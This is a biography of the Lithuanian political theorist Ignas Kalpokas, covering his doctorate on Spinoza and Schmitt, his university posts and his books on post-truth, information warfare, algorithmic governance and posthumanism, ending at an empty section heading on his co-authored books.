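# Ignas Kalpokas: a professional biography of the Lithuanian political theorist

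## Education, university posts and present role

Ignas Kalpokas is a Lithuanian political theorist at Vytautas Magnus University (VMU) in Kaunas. He is an associate professor in the university's department of public communications and a researcher at its V. Kavolis Transdisciplinary Research Institute. Most of his books are about how digital technology affects political life. They deal with post-truth, in which a claim's emotional appeal counts for more than its accuracy, and with algorithmic governance, the use of data-driven software and the design of digital environments to steer behaviour. Later ones cover deepfakes (realistic video, images or sound made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen) and the choices societies face over AI more generally. He began with a quite different subject, writing his doctorate on the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza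 and the twentieth-century German jurist Carl Schmitt.

Political theorists study the basic concepts of politics, such as the state, law and sovereignty, and ask how people ought to govern themselves as well as how they do. Kalpokas (2016) opens his doctoral thesis, *The Question of Ordering*, by remarking that disagreements over who has ultimate power, where it comes from and what should constrain it have driven political thought since it began. He meant the thesis both to analyse communal life and to offer "normative prescriptions" for conducting it, which is also what the field tries to do. Political theorists argue from concepts and other people's texts, and seldom run surveys or experiments. Readers judge their work by whether its concepts are coherent and explain anything.

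The other label attached to his work is posthumanism, a family of theories that treat humans as bound up with technology and nature, not as separate from or above them. Posthumanists attribute agency, the capacity to act and make a difference, to groupings of people, code and devices. If someone shares a news story that a platform's software put at the top of their screen, a posthumanist would attribute the act to the person, the phone and the ranking software together, while most people would attribute it to the person alone. Posthumanism is easily confused with transhumanism, the hope of improving human bodies and minds by technical means, but a posthumanist need not share that hope.

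Kalpokas came to posthumanism after his doctorate. His thesis covered only human affairs, leaving out non-human animals partly for lack of space and partly because neither Spinoza nor Schmitt had taken much interest in them.

### The Nottingham doctorate

Kalpokas wrote the thesis in the School of Politics and International Relations at the University of Nottingham in England. He uses "ordering", the key word in its title, to mean political order as a continuing process, not a fixed state. Mark Wenman was his first supervisor, and Gulshan Khan and Lucy Sargisson were each his second supervisor for a time. Kalpokas also cites Wenman in the footnotes, among recent writers on constitutive power, which is a community's power to create its institutions, and constituted power, which is the power of the institutions already created. This distinction organises the whole thesis, so he and Wenman evidently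 worked on the same subject. The Sir Francis Hill Award, a university scholarship, allowed Kalpokas to concentrate on research for the last two years of the thesis.

His earlier education is harder to establish. The title page of the thesis has "BA, MA" after his name but gives no universities or years.

The two universities' records give different dates for the doctorate. *Kalpokas, Ignas*, a Vytautas Magnus University staff record, gives 2015. The title page of the thesis, *The question of ordering*, gives March 2016, and Nottingham's repository, where Kalpokas deposited it on 24 November 2016, also lists it under 2016. That is clearly the right year for the thesis, since it comes from the document itself and from the university that examined it. It is probably the better year for the degree too, because Nottingham would hardly have awarded a doctorate in 2015 for a thesis submitted the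 following March, although neither the title page nor the repository entry gives the day the university conferred it. The 2015 date may just be a clerical error at Vytautas Magnus.

### Teaching in Kaunas and Klaipėda

Kalpokas's first book, *Creativity and Limitation in Political Communities*, follows his thesis almost chapter for chapter. By the time it came out, he was a lecturer at two Lithuanian universities, Vytautas Magnus University (VMU) and LCC International University, according to the author biography from its publisher, Routledge. *Dr. I.Kalpokas Published New International Monograph*, a VMU faculty news item about the book, lists him as a lecturer in the department of public communication.

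He then became a *docentas* at VMU in 2019, according to the university's staff record. This Lithuanian academic rank is between lecturer and professor, and universities usually translate it as associate professor.

LCC is a much smaller, private university in the port city of Klaipėda. It has fewer than 800 students, most of them from abroad, and follows the North American liberal arts model with an emphasis on Christian values. Kalpokas taught in international relations, a field in which LCC has offered a bachelor's programme, International Relations and Development, since 2015. A political theorist fits in reasonably well there, because students of international relations also use the concepts of sovereignty and the state.

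His work in the job included presenting papers at two conferences in 2019. In April he returned to Nottingham for one of the largest events in British political studies, according to LCC International University's *Political Studies Association Annual International Conference in Nottingham, 2019* (2019). His paper, "Affect, Attention, and Algorithm in Machinic Politics", discussed how digital technologies affect political action and thinking. He also met publishers and promoted his latest book at the time, *A Political Theory of Post-Truth*, at the Palgrave Macmillan stand. In June he attended a conference on teaching politics in an era of populism, organised by the British and American political science associations and two other scholarly bodies. His paper there examined how students acquire information in an environment shaped by algorithms. He wrote it with two LCC undergraduates or graduates,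 one of whom presented it with him, as LCC International University's *Ignas Kalpokas and Presentation of "Students' Algorithmic Selves"* (2019) records. By mid-2019 algorithms were part of his teaching as well as his research, and he published a book about them that year.

Sources differ on his title at LCC. He is an "instructor" in the April item and an "assistant professor" in the June item, but he may not have been promoted in between, since North American colleges use "instructor" loosely for anyone who teaches. An author note on a German book site, *Ignas Kalpokas*, lists him as an associate professor at both LCC and VMU. That would put him one rank higher at LCC than in 2019, but the note is undated, so it is unclear when he moved up.

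### A theorist in a journalism department

Kalpokas had just written a thesis on Spinoza when he joined VMU's department of public communications. The department belongs to the Faculty of Political Science and Diplomacy, which also has departments of political science and of philosophy and social critique, either of which might seem a more obvious fit. According to Vytautas Magnus University's *Department of Public Communications*, the department goes back to a graduate school of journalism that opened in 1998. It added an undergraduate degree in public communication in 2010 and now has more than 30 professors, lecturers and doctoral students.

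Research in the department covers journalism, media policy, propaganda analysis, information warfare and datafication, which is the turning of everyday behaviour into data that companies or governments can analyse, sell and use to make predictions. Gintautas Mažeikis, a professor, combines political philosophy with the study of propaganda. Darius Amilevičius, an associate professor, works on software for detecting disinformation, and several other colleagues specialise in machine learning or language technology. Kalpokas's own entry lists "cyber security and hybrid conflicts" together with media, culture and political theory. Hybrid conflict usually means hostile action that mixes military pressure with other tools, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. *Information warfare on social media*, one of his articles, examines information warfare from the perspective of brand management, a subject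 that a communications department would teach anyway.

Kalpokas's books after the first cover the subjects his department studies. As a scholar of political order who works among journalists and specialists in disinformation, he has good reason to ask how their material affects his concepts. But it would be too much to say that the department made him a theorist of digital media.

In 2018 the department's scholars received a UNESCO Chair, a title the United Nations' education, science and culture agency gives to university teams for work on a particular theme. Their theme is media and information literacy, roughly the skills people need to find, judge and use what they read and watch. Vytautas Magnus University's *UNESCO Chair on Media and Information Literacy for Inclusive Knowledge Societies* lists research on disinformation and cybersecurity among the chair's main activities, along with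 training for teachers, librarians and policymakers.

The department at Vytautas Magnus University (VMU) offers a bachelor's degree in Public Communication and a master's degree in Integrated Communication, both taught in Lithuanian. Kalpokas leads its third programme, a master's degree in Future Media and Journalism taught in English. Its students study how to keep up the aspirations of classical journalism while dealing with the problems of a social life that depends on digital technology. They also get practical training in the department's media lab, which has radio and video studios. The department describes the degree as the most ambitious of VMU's graduate programmes. VMU still listed all three programmes, unchanged, in December 2025. It also offers a four-year doctoral programme in English, which the study portal entry *PhD studies in Communication and Information* describes as concerned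 with the political, economic, cultural and technological forces that shape the media.

Kalpokas's role leading the master's degree is separate from that of head of department, which Kristina Juraitė, a professor who works on media literacy, media transformations and audiences, held in May 2025. VMU's staff list at the time listed Kalpokas as an associate professor. The UNESCO Chair's page also named Juraitė as head that spring.

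### The research institute and the post in Warsaw

Kalpokas also holds a research position at VMU's V. Kavolis Institute, named after the Lithuanian-American sociologist Vytautas Kavolis. Vytautas Magnus University's *V. Kavolio institutas / Vytautas Kavolis Interdisciplinary Research Institute* gives the founding date as 1 December 2022. The institute groups researchers from more than ten fields and five faculties by theme rather than by department, and describes itself as the first consolidated university research institute in Lithuania. It uses "transdisciplinary" to mean that scholars from several disciplines work on one problem together and bring in partners from outside the university. It also aims to inform public debate and policy.

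Kalpokas's most recent book, *Societies at an AI Crossroads*, carries the institute's name. Routledge published it as an open access title in 2025. He wrote it with Julija Kalpokienė, a lawyer and fellow researcher at the institute. The V. Kavolis Institute's *A Book About Societies at AI Crossroads* explains that the book is part of a project to strengthen the institute's research, which Lithuania's research council and education ministry fund under an agreement of December 2023. In March 2026 the university's main website carried the same announcement, Vytautas Magnus University's *A Book by VMU Researchers on Societies at an AI Crossroads*, which also describes both authors as researchers at the institute. The research post is therefore the best documented part of his present position, followed closely by the associate professorship. VMU's staff record still listed him as an employee with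 the rank of *docentas* in November 2025.

LoveReading, a British bookseller, lists him on its page *Books By Ignas Kalpokas* as a senior researcher at the Kavolis Institute, with research positions at LCC and at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics in Poland. The biographical note is undated, but it cannot be older than December 2022 because it mentions the institute. If it is accurate, his connection with LCC continued after he taught there in 2019 and had by then come to include research.

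The Warsaw position is less certain. The only evidence for it is this note, which gives no title, starting date or description of his work there. Authors commonly provide such notes themselves, so there is no particular reason to doubt that the connection existed, but it could be anything from a salaried job to an unpaid affiliation.

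## From Spinoza and Schmitt to post-truth politics

Kalpokas's doctoral thesis is about how a political community can keep order when its members no longer take authority for granted. He argues that no order is permanent. People make rules, live under them for a time and then renegotiate them, which is why he writes of "ordering". He thinks scholars who study only the rules in force at one moment ignore the conditions that produced those rules and will eventually overturn them.

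Most people do not experience politics this way, he thinks, because it would be very hard to live under rules while fully aware that they could just as well have been different. Every order therefore has to pass for something more, perhaps the rational or natural way to live. Much of the thesis is about this mismatch between political orders, which have no ultimate foundation, and the people living under them, who need to believe they have one.

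### The four elements of ordering

Kalpokas divides ordering into four elements: the state, sovereignty, law and politics. The state is the institutional structure that holds a community together and marks who belongs to it, and he compares it to an exoskeleton. Sovereignty is the community's power to decide what shape that structure takes. Inside this framework, law supplies the rules, and politics is the struggle over which principle they should follow.

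He also sorts the elements by where their power comes from. The state and law belong to constituted power, which works from the top down through existing institutions, while sovereignty and politics belong to constitutive power, which works from the bottom up. In his view, both kinds of power create and restrict. Institutions, for example, limit a community but also give it a definite form, without which it could hardly act as a community.

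Kalpokas turns to Spinoza for a theory of why people accept institutions. Spinoza held that every being strives to persevere in existence, and that in humans this striving is a desire that never runs out. People pursue what seems likely to bring pleasure and avoid what seems likely to bring pain, but they often misjudge both and so come into conflict. They are also weak on their own. For Spinoza, a person's right extends only as far as their power, so someone living alone has almost no rights worth having, and people gain both power and rights by joining together. Kalpokas calls law a prosthesis for reason, because the state gets people to behave reasonably whether or not they understand why.

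Kalpokas points out an unattractive side of this view. If the state stands for reason, anyone who opposes it also becomes an enemy of reason. Spinoza thought rulers faced limits, since a tyrant either provokes a revolt or weakens the people on whom the state depends. But in a democracy the people are the sovereign, so nobody is left to check them.

Kalpokas traces Schmitt's whole political theory to the biblical stories of the Fall and Cain's murder of Abel. After Eden, humans no longer had access to certainty, so no order they set up can have an ultimate ground, but they are too prone to violence to live without order. Schmitt found a model of this predicament in Hamlet, who faces conflicting demands and has no higher authority to settle them. In politics, the sovereign has to decide, and can suspend the existing order in an emergency and settle what belongs to the community. Because nothing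 can prove the decision right, Schmitt thinks order needs something like a theology, with people treating the laws that follow from the decision much as believers treat divine commandments.

Kalpokas largely reverses the roles that many scholars assign to Spinoza and Schmitt. They treat Spinoza as the philosopher of constitutive power, because he emphasized the creative force of the multitude, and Schmitt as the philosopher of constituted power. In Kalpokas's reading, Spinoza measures every community against a single standard, reason, which makes for stability. Schmitt has no such standard, so people can always challenge the existing order. In Spinoza's theory, any change in the people is at once a change in the state, while in Schmitt's the state lags behind, which gives people a reason to act.

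Kalpokas calls his method "reading-as-movement" and compares it to a swinging pendulum. He rejects the word "synthesis" because he thinks Spinoza's and Schmitt's premises are too different to merge. In his account, a political order begins without any ground, as Schmitt held, but once established it has to look rational, as Spinoza's state does. When it stops fitting the community, people challenge it, but they too have to appeal to some higher ideal, because nobody makes sacrifices for a cause they regard as arbitrary. If they win, their ideal becomes the new official truth and the process starts again. In a separate article, *Rethinking the sovereign*, he adds the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to the pair and again argues that a new status quo must look as if it had always been natural.

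### A protest movement in office

Suppose, in an example that does not come from the thesis, that people in a small republic begin to protest against corruption. They say the governing parties serve only themselves and the real nation wants honest government. This is constitutive power, but the protesters already depend on constituted power, since the state's citizenship and election laws determine who "the nation" is and how it can speak. The movement forms a party, wins an election, takes over the ministries and passes an anti-corruption law. It describes its victory as what the people had wanted all along. Within a few years it is defending that law against new protesters, who say the party has become a new establishment.

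If the movement had lost, its members might have been remembered as extremists. Kalpokas accepts that a challenger who fails risks becoming a public enemy, and that the norm it fought for turns out never to have been valid in that situation. That makes it difficult to say why anyone should prefer a democratic movement to a brutal one, if both can win. He concedes that political contestation does not rule out any outcome, "no matter how terrible", but answers that belief in a higher standard allows people to judge what their rulers do. This helps only partly, because on his own account the standard is one more belief without a foundation, and the winners can replace it. The theory also draws on Western Christian theology, and he allows that it might apply directly only to societies with that background.

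*Creativity and Limitation in Political Communities* presents the same theory as an account of the tension between popular and establishment powers, at a time when anti-establishment feeling was rising in Western democracies. Routledge quotes an endorsement from Lasse Thomassen, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, who calls the book "carefully argued" and sums up its message as "we are never done with politics". Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so this one shows little about how other political theorists received the book.

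### States as brands

Kalpokas turned to social media the year he submitted the thesis. In *Social Media*, Kalpokas (2016) takes the term mimesis, the artistic representation of reality, from Plato's *Republic* and uses it for a coherent picture of the world designed to change what people think and do. Other writers had described "memetic" warfare, in which catchy images spread rapidly from user to user. He thinks they had missed what moves people to act. Sharing an image takes little effort and often leads to no further action, whereas a story that explains what has gone wrong and who should put it right can turn scattered users into a movement.

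In his account, the organisers of a hostile campaign usually attach new meanings to stories their audience already accepts, rather than contradict its beliefs. Trolls, who post half-truths under assumed or hidden identities, start circulating the material. Ordinary users then spread the story and add to it, until the organisers have little left to do. Nobody suspects these users of having an agenda, and often they have none. Such campaigns usually aim to weaken trust among groups of citizens and between citizens and their government, because a divided country is easier to act against.

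Such stories have to seem true, whether or not they are. Kalpokas gives the example of MH17, the passenger plane shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Some people believe that a Russian missile destroyed it and others that a Ukrainian fighter jet did. He means that people act on what they believe, not that belief changes the facts. Democracy makes this worse in one respect, because citizens are expected to have opinions on every important question, including the many they know little about, and a simple story makes those opinions easier to form.

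He also thinks that parties' images now matter more than their ideologies. Voters will regard a cut in benefits as sensible if they see the governing party as economically competent, but as heartless if they see it as the party of the rich. *Information warfare on social media*, published on 25 October 2017, nine days after his first book, extends this idea to marketing by treating the state as a brand. Like a company, a state has to project an image, both to unite its population and to win support abroad. A hostile power attacks by building a counter-brand, a damaging image of the same state, and recruits "sofa warriors" to spread it. Kalpokas regards these ordinary people, who pass the material on from home without realising whom they are helping, as a threat to national security.

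Comparing a state to a brand explains why a government cannot undo the damage from a false claim just by rebutting it, since a reputation is more than a set of factual statements. Kalpokas had already concluded in 2016 that more accurate information would not be enough. He wanted Western governments and NATO to run their own narrative campaigns, aimed first at domestic audiences. This is the most questionable part of his argument, because if distrust of government makes a country vulnerable, citizens who discover such a campaign may trust their government even less. He also builds his case from theory and other people's research, and shows how a campaign could work but not how often one succeeds.

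### Post-truth as collusion

In *A Political Theory of Post-Truth*, Kalpokas (2019) treats post-truth as a collusion in which audiences willingly join communicators in creating aspirational narratives. He rejects the common view that it is mainly manipulation. Suppose a politician tells a declining factory town that its best years are about to return. Residents share the speech, add photographs of the old factory and make up slogans, and the politician repeats the most popular ones. Some residents may doubt that the factory will ever reopen, but they join in because the story gives them a more satisfying picture of their town and of themselves.

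Pleasure is therefore central to the theory. Kalpokas argues that people collectively try to make their encounter with the world as pleasant as possible, while political actors compete to set the dominant standard for a pleasing picture of it. Digital media matter because of mediatisation, communications scholars' term for the way more and more areas of life follow the logic of the media and people do more of their everyday activities through them. This gives politicians good reason to choose words that hold attention and spread easily. His 2016 article helps explain why social media suit this so well, since they let an audience write and distribute a story as well as listen to it.

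He had explained the appeal of post-truth more fully the year before in *On guilt and post-truth escapism* (2018), which draws on Schmitt and the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche. The article argues that human beings are not self-sufficient, and that the resulting guilt and debt hold groups together. Schmitt had criticised political romantics for denying such ties and imagining themselves as masters of their own lives. Kalpokas argues that post-truth politicians offer the same fantasy, in which the world arranges itself around each person's existing opinions. But the debts remain, and a politics that denies them weakens the bonds between citizens. In a review of *Post-Truth*, by the British journalist Evan Davis, Kalpokas similarly wrote that talk with no regard for truth can be a welcome escape.

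The reviews that Palgrave Macmillan quotes are favourable. Roderick Howlett, who reviewed Kalpokas's book for the *LSE Review of Books* in February 2019, found it "nuanced and lucid" and called its picture of the future perceptive but alarming. Gabriele Cosentino of the Lebanese American University described it as the most thorough theoretical discussion of post-truth then available. *Post-istina između politike i teorije* (Cvrtila, 2021), a review article in Croatian, discusses Kalpokas's book together with one of Cosentino's own and a collection edited by Rosemary Overell and Brett Nicholls.

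The most serious challenge to the idea of collusion comes from scholars who blame the powerful. The philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi wrote in 2021 that "post-truth is an invention of the powerful, not the powerless", and the media scholar Jayson Harsin has described constant and sophisticated attempts to dupe the public. Neither was reviewing the book, but if they are right, "collusion" spreads the blame too widely. In *Nostalgic Post-truth*, Kalpokas and Bureiko (2024) quote both and reply to such accounts in general. They argue that these writers long for an age of reason that never existed and divide the public into those who can handle the truth and those who are too gullible. In their view, this nostalgia has the same structure as populism, which also promises to bring back something great that the country has lost.

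That is a fair criticism of the tone of much writing on post-truth, but it does not settle who deceives whom. A critic can be condescending and still be right that someone has misled the public. Kalpokas's own sofa warriors, for example, may enjoy a story without knowing that a foreign government planted it. Collusion probably explains the appeal of such stories better than their origin.

### What he kept from the thesis

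Some links between the two books are explicit. Spinoza is a main source for both, as Howlett and Cosentino note about the second. The 2018 article draws on Schmitt again. Kalpokas and Bureiko reuse vocabulary from the thesis when they call politics a "tragic" domain, in which people compete and suffer although social life has no ultimate ground.

Other links are inferences from reading the works together. In the thesis Kalpokas wrote that "Truth is always the name of an exalted contingency", by which he meant that a community treats one possible view of the world as beyond dispute. The post-truth book describes a contest to set a dominant standard of pleasure, which looks like the same process with pleasure in place of reason. His use of Spinoza seems to have changed accordingly. The thesis drew mostly on Spinoza's idea of a rational order that keeps desire in check, whereas the theory of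 post-truth draws more on his account of desire. The call for Western governments to promote their values at home also fits the earlier theory, in which no order survives unless people believe in it.

The later work is in tension with the thesis, where Kalpokas argued that life in common would become unbearable if people saw that their political order had no foundation. Kalpokas and Bureiko now describe post-truth as the moment when it becomes evident that nobody has a privileged claim to knowledge. If both claims are right, post-truth should be making communal life very hard to bear. The 2018 article suggests a way to reconcile them, though Kalpokas does not present it as one: people who see that the foundation is missing may retreat into a more agreeable fantasy.

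## Algorithmic governance and the posthuman books

Kalpokas's theory of post-truth depends on communicators finding out what their audiences enjoy. In *Joy to the World* (2020), an article on the satisfactions of post-truth, he explains that they can now do this by analysing large amounts of data. He had already taken the idea further in *Affective Encounters of the Algorithmic Kind* (2019), where he describes a change more fundamental than fake news, "a posthuman turn in politics".

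*Algorithmic Governance: Politics and Law in the Post-Human Era* came out in October 2019, a few months after that article. The 120-page book is mainly about the power of online platforms. Kalpokas describes forms of algorithmic governance ranging from nudges, which change how people see their choices without forbidding anything, to digital environments whose design determines what people can do in them.

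### Lives as data

*Algorithmic Governance* (2019) opens with the pop song "Every Breath You Take" by The Police, which Kalpokas grew up hearing on the radio. It still sounds to him like a stalker's anthem, and he takes it as a fair description of life online, where companies record and measure almost everything people do.

Kalpokas describes a way of governing that deals with effects rather than causes. Platform operators collect as much data as possible, look for correlations and use them to predict what people will do. If a food delivery company found that people who watch cooking videos on Sunday night order takeaways on Monday, it could send them a discount on Monday afternoon without knowing why the two are linked. Kalpokas objects that this changes the standing of the person, because companies come to care only about the data trail and mistake it for the person who left it.

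In this arrangement, a company can sell people's data, or access to it, and then use the same data to get something else from them, such as a purchase or, for a political campaign, a vote. In the chapter *Data*, Kalpokas adds that datafication now extends to homes and human bodies through internet-connected household devices and self-tracking. The largest platforms gain most because every new user makes a platform more useful to the others and gives its owner more to observe. He concludes that nothing lies outside commercial data any more, which is an exaggeration. He is a little more careful in the introduction, where he writes that platforms will have no outside "very soon (if not already)".

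### A ban and a feed

Companies that can predict behaviour can also regulate it, and Kalpokas compares their methods with law, the traditional regulator. The chapter's title, *The Code That Is Law*, plays on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's slogan "code is law". Kalpokas finds that code reaches further into daily life than law does, works less openly and serves different interests.

Suppose a parliament wants people to stop betting online late at night, so it bans online betting after midnight. It has to debate and publish the ban, which applies to everyone. A man who wants to bet at one in the morning can find out that the law forbids it. He can obey, bet anyway and risk a fine, challenge the law in court, or vote for a party that promises to repeal it.

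Now suppose there is no ban, but after midnight a video platform's recommendation feed replaces his betting tips with comedy clips, because the software predicts that he will watch those for longer. He may bet just as little as he would under the ban, but he has neither obeyed nor broken a rule, and he probably doesn't know that anything has changed. His neighbour may see a different feed. Next month a betting firm may pay for more space, and the same software will then steer him back to the betting site.

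In the second case the man sleeps well only because that happens to suit the company's interests, and he has no vote on what those interests are. This is why Kalpokas stresses that algorithmic governance is private. Public authorities used to make and enforce most of the rules people lived by, whereas platform companies act mainly on their own need for data and efficiency. The contrast is less sharp than he makes it, though, because the parliament could also regulate the feed.

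Legal theorists are still arguing about how far code will displace law. Lucy (2024) suggests in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* that familiar legal systems are moving from law towards technological management. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) respond to Lucy and two other theorists. Kalpokas took up the subject before either article, but Lessig had set out the basic idea some twenty years earlier.

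### Why people go along with it

In *Personalisation, Emotion, and Nudging*, Kalpokas criticises scholars of algorithmic governance for neglecting pleasure. Companies constantly compete for attention, and people close a dull feed, so a company has to please people in order to steer them. Comedy clips, for example, only work if the viewer likes them. Courts don't need to please people, because a law binds even those who dislike it.

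Aistis Žekevičius, of the Lithuanian Culture Research Institute, considers this perhaps the strongest and most original part of the book. His review, *Posthumanistinis etiudas apie algoritminį valdymą* (2021), appeared in a journal of Kalpokas's own university, but Žekevičius does not hold back his criticisms. The praise is deserved, because writers who concentrate on surveillance can explain how companies come to know so much about people but have more trouble explaining why people keep coming back. Kalpokas argues that this kind of power works through users' own enjoyment. The designer attaches the intended choice to something the user already enjoys, or gets the user to enjoy the choice itself.

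He then makes a stronger claim, that designers can arrange the options so that people "simply cannot fail to choose" the intended one. This fits badly with the rest of the chapter, because a nudge is by definition something people can resist, and companies would hardly need to work so hard at pleasing users who could not resist. The claim is more believable for a single app, where everything on the screen may suit the company, than for a person's whole evening, since people can still put down their phones. Only observing actual users could show how often they do that.

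### Agency without a single owner

It is hard to say who decided that the man would not bet. He tapped on the clips himself, but he chose them from a selection that software had ranked using data about him and many other people. In *Agency and the Posthuman Shape of Law*, Kalpokas takes the posthumanist view that people, code and devices act together in what he calls an assemblage. He rejects both the idea that humans hold a privileged place and the fear that algorithms now control human life. Žekevičius considers this the book's greatest strength as a way of understanding the subject, because it avoids both extremes.

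It is less satisfactory as a guide to responsibility. If the feed turns back to betting and the man loses his savings, "the assemblage did it" may be a good description of how he lost them, but it doesn't tell him whom to sue. The company's engineers, unlike his phone, made a choice when they decided what the ranking should aim for. Kalpokas wants to allow for treating nonhuman agents on a par with human ones, and the company might use that as an excuse.

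Lucy starts instead from an account of human agency, argues that legal regulation already relies on it, and asks whether it can survive under technological management. A posthumanist would probably answer that the agency Lucy wants to protect never belonged to humans alone. The disagreement matters because the feed may take away some of the man's agency on Lucy's approach, while on Kalpokas's it mostly changes which people and things he acts with.

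### Rights, legitimacy and law

A theory that spreads agency so widely also creates a problem for law, because courts usually judge rules by whether they respect the rights of individuals. In *Dis-imagining Rights, Legitimacy, and the Foundations of Politics*, Kalpokas concedes that a posthumanist can no longer reasonably rely on human rights as a standard. He nevertheless compares algorithmic governance with parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to show how many familiar assumptions have become doubtful. One is the presumption of innocence, because authorities that use algorithms to prevent crime may act against people who have not yet done anything.

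The comparison works as a warning, but most readers will think such policing is wrong because it violates the suspect's rights, and he has just given up that reason.

Kalpokas also worries about political community. The historian Benedict Anderson called nations "imagined communities" because their members feel they belong together although most will never meet. Kalpokas writes of "dis-imagined communities". As Žekevičius summarises the argument, people in personalised cocoons find it increasingly hard to agree on anything as a community. This should matter to Kalpokas, whose doctoral thesis made political order depend on shared belief. Voters without a common picture of their society can hardly judge together whether platforms govern it well. Kalpokas also doubts that law in its traditional form can control algorithmic governance.

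Žekevičius points out that the book's title leads readers to expect more about politics and law than they get. Kalpokas defends this by arguing that law deals with the major conditions of life, while algorithmic governance works on its smallest details, such as what a person sees from one minute to the next. That is a good reason to study feeds closely, but it does not help a reader who wants to know which laws fail and whether better ones might succeed.

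### Love against optimisation

The last chapter, *Conclusion/Manifesto*, is the most unusual. Kalpokas thinks algorithmic governance turns people into objects and commodities for others to use as efficiently as possible. He sees this as anthropocentrism gone wrong. In his view, people's relations with nature and technology have tilted too far towards digital technology and the companies that profit from it. After dismissing some other remedies, he proposes love as a way to restore care and balance.

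He means love for people and their surroundings, and he regards it as perhaps the only truly radical act left in a desensitised world. He also wants people to write future algorithms out of love rather than to optimise. In the invented case, the feed might stop offering clips at one in the morning so that the man goes to bed.

Žekevičius calls love a hopeful antidote but doubts that private companies would have any interest in such software unless they could make money from love as well. He jokes that the Vatican might develop it. Kalpokas's own earlier chapters support this doubt. If a platform has power only as long as it holds people's attention, a company that encourages its users to log off and sleep gives up both income and influence. Public broadcasters or charities could write software on other principles, but they would still have to compete with feeds designed to be as enjoyable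 as possible. Kalpokas may have seen the problem, since he describes love only as "the closest thing to an emancipatory strategy available".

Žekevičius also finds it difficult to tell Kalpokas's own view from those of the many authors he quotes. The introduction supports this criticism. In it, Kalpokas takes the contrast between causes and effects from one scholar and his list of the technical developments behind algorithmic governance from two others. The idea that people are both the source and the target of data comes from Shoshana Zuboff, known for her work on surveillance capitalism. Kalpokas's originality is easier to see in the chapters on pleasure and love. Žekevičius still recommends the book as a concise introduction for students and new researchers, and calls it the first fuller study in Lithuanian academia of how algorithmic systems affect individuals.

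Kalpokas discussed the book on *Black Box*, a podcast of the Algorithmic Governance Research Network, to which he belongs. In her 2021 episode notes, the host, Tereza Østbø Kuldova, wrote that they talked about the logic of algorithms and the resulting "hybridization of governance". She quotes the passage in which he says that this form of governance replaces causes with trends and turns people into data generators. Her own conclusions are more drastic. She thinks that law itself is becoming personalised, like a targeted advertisement, and that the constantly changing rules of the Covid-19 pandemic came from the same way of thinking. In the notes, she presents the book as a diagnosis and does not mention love or answer the doubt about who would write the software.

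### Life as a beta version

Kalpokas returned to the theory of agency in *Towards an affective philosophy of the digital* (2021), which draws on Spinoza. Spinoza believed that everything is part of a single substance, with thought and physical extension as two of its attributes. Kalpokas infers that people, code and devices are not as separate as they seem, and he locates agency in the flows of affect between them, roughly the ways they move and change one another. In this view, it is not unnatural for people to be entangled with technology, because humans have always been embedded in their surroundings.

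He builds a broader theory on this idea in *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman: A Permanently Beta Life* (Emerald, September 2021). Software developers release a beta version to users before it is finished, see what goes wrong and change it. Kalpokas thinks people and their environments are now always in this condition. Users test a platform by using it, and its software tests them by showing them different material and recording how they respond. A company can also test its choices in advance on a model built from someone's data, so that the person arrives in an environment they seem to have already approved.

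The book applies this to the digital environment, the self and politics in turn. Kalpokas argues that even collective identities and political leadership become open to "relentless beta testing". A party might, for example, show small groups of voters ten versions of its leader's message and build the campaign around the one they share most. It would then be hard to tell whether the leader had persuaded the voters or been shaped by them.

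Kalpokas acknowledges that much of this is old. The media scholar Dallas Smythe argued in 1981 that broadcasters treat audiences as a commodity and sell them to advertisers in bulk. Kalpokas agrees that audiences are a commodity but thinks the way they are sold has changed. Automated auctions now offer advertisers particular people, chosen for their personal characteristics, and sell them all day instead of during a favourite programme.

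Two of his revisions to the earlier book matter most. He replaces "assemblage" with "agglomeration" because an assemblage suggests that somebody assembled it, or at least meant to, while an agglomeration can form without a plan. His list of its elements is also longer, and includes the natural environment and people's ideas and identities alongside code and devices. The new word suits his theory better, but it makes the problem of responsibility worse, because a company does plan its feed and a term chosen to avoid implying intention may hide that.

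He also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about prediction. In 2019 he treated the growing predictability of individuals as a main source of platforms' power. In 2021 he argued that data do not provide the predictability that their promoters claim, because every element of an agglomeration keeps changing the others. Both could be true if companies can predict a person's next click quite well but not the combined effect of millions of clicks. Platforms would then more closely resemble the political orders in his thesis, which are never permanently settled, although he does not make this comparison in his introduction.

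Kalpokas wrote much of the book during the lockdowns of 2020, partly in a Lithuanian village, and he uses the experience as evidence. Frost could destroy a crop there, while his teaching and food deliveries depended on an internet connection. He thinks this makes sense of a "flat ontology", the view that humans do not rank above everything else that exists. The experience does show how dependent people are, but someone can accept that and still believe that humans matter more than the things they depend on.

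Building on this outlook, the book's last chapter proposes that scholars study whole agglomerations instead of starting from the human being. This approach complicates his criticism of platforms. In 2019 he could say that the balance between people and technology had gone wrong and needed repair. He now says that the self-mastery people are losing was always an illusion, which makes it harder to explain what they have lost.

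### Escapes from technological change

Kalpokas's next solo book, *Technological Governance and Escapism in Times of Accelerated Change* (2024), is about how people cope with rapid technological change and with being governed by technology. He classes many of these responses as escapism. Some people long for a past in which nothing limited human reason and agency, which he thinks is a fantasy. Others look forward to a future in which technology will improve society and give everyone more power. One chapter covers artificial intelligence, and another covers the metaverse, the idea of a shared virtual world, whose escapism he calls "less-than-novel".

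Escapism and nostalgia were already themes of his work on post-truth. The new book adds hopeful visions of progress to these themes, which is risky for him because a reader may fairly ask whether his own call for algorithms written out of love was also escapist.

He does not think escapism is unavoidable, and he looks to critical disability studies for an alternative. Scholars in that field question the ideal of the self-sufficient, able-bodied person and examine how social arrangements disable people. The field is a good choice for a posthumanist. A blind woman who uses a screen reader, for example, has no reason to see her reliance on software as a loss of independence or a step towards becoming superhuman. She cares whether the software works, what it costs and whether its makers listened to people like her. Kalpokas wants an ethically equitable relationship between humans and technology,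 and such questions give that aim more practical content than love did in 2019.

Palgrave Macmillan published the 110-page book in a series on information technology and global governance. Vytautas Magnus University's record of *Technological governance and escapism in times of accelerated change* lists the author's affiliation as the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, which supports the bookseller's note placing him there.

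## Books with Julija Kalpokienė on deepfakes, creativity and AI

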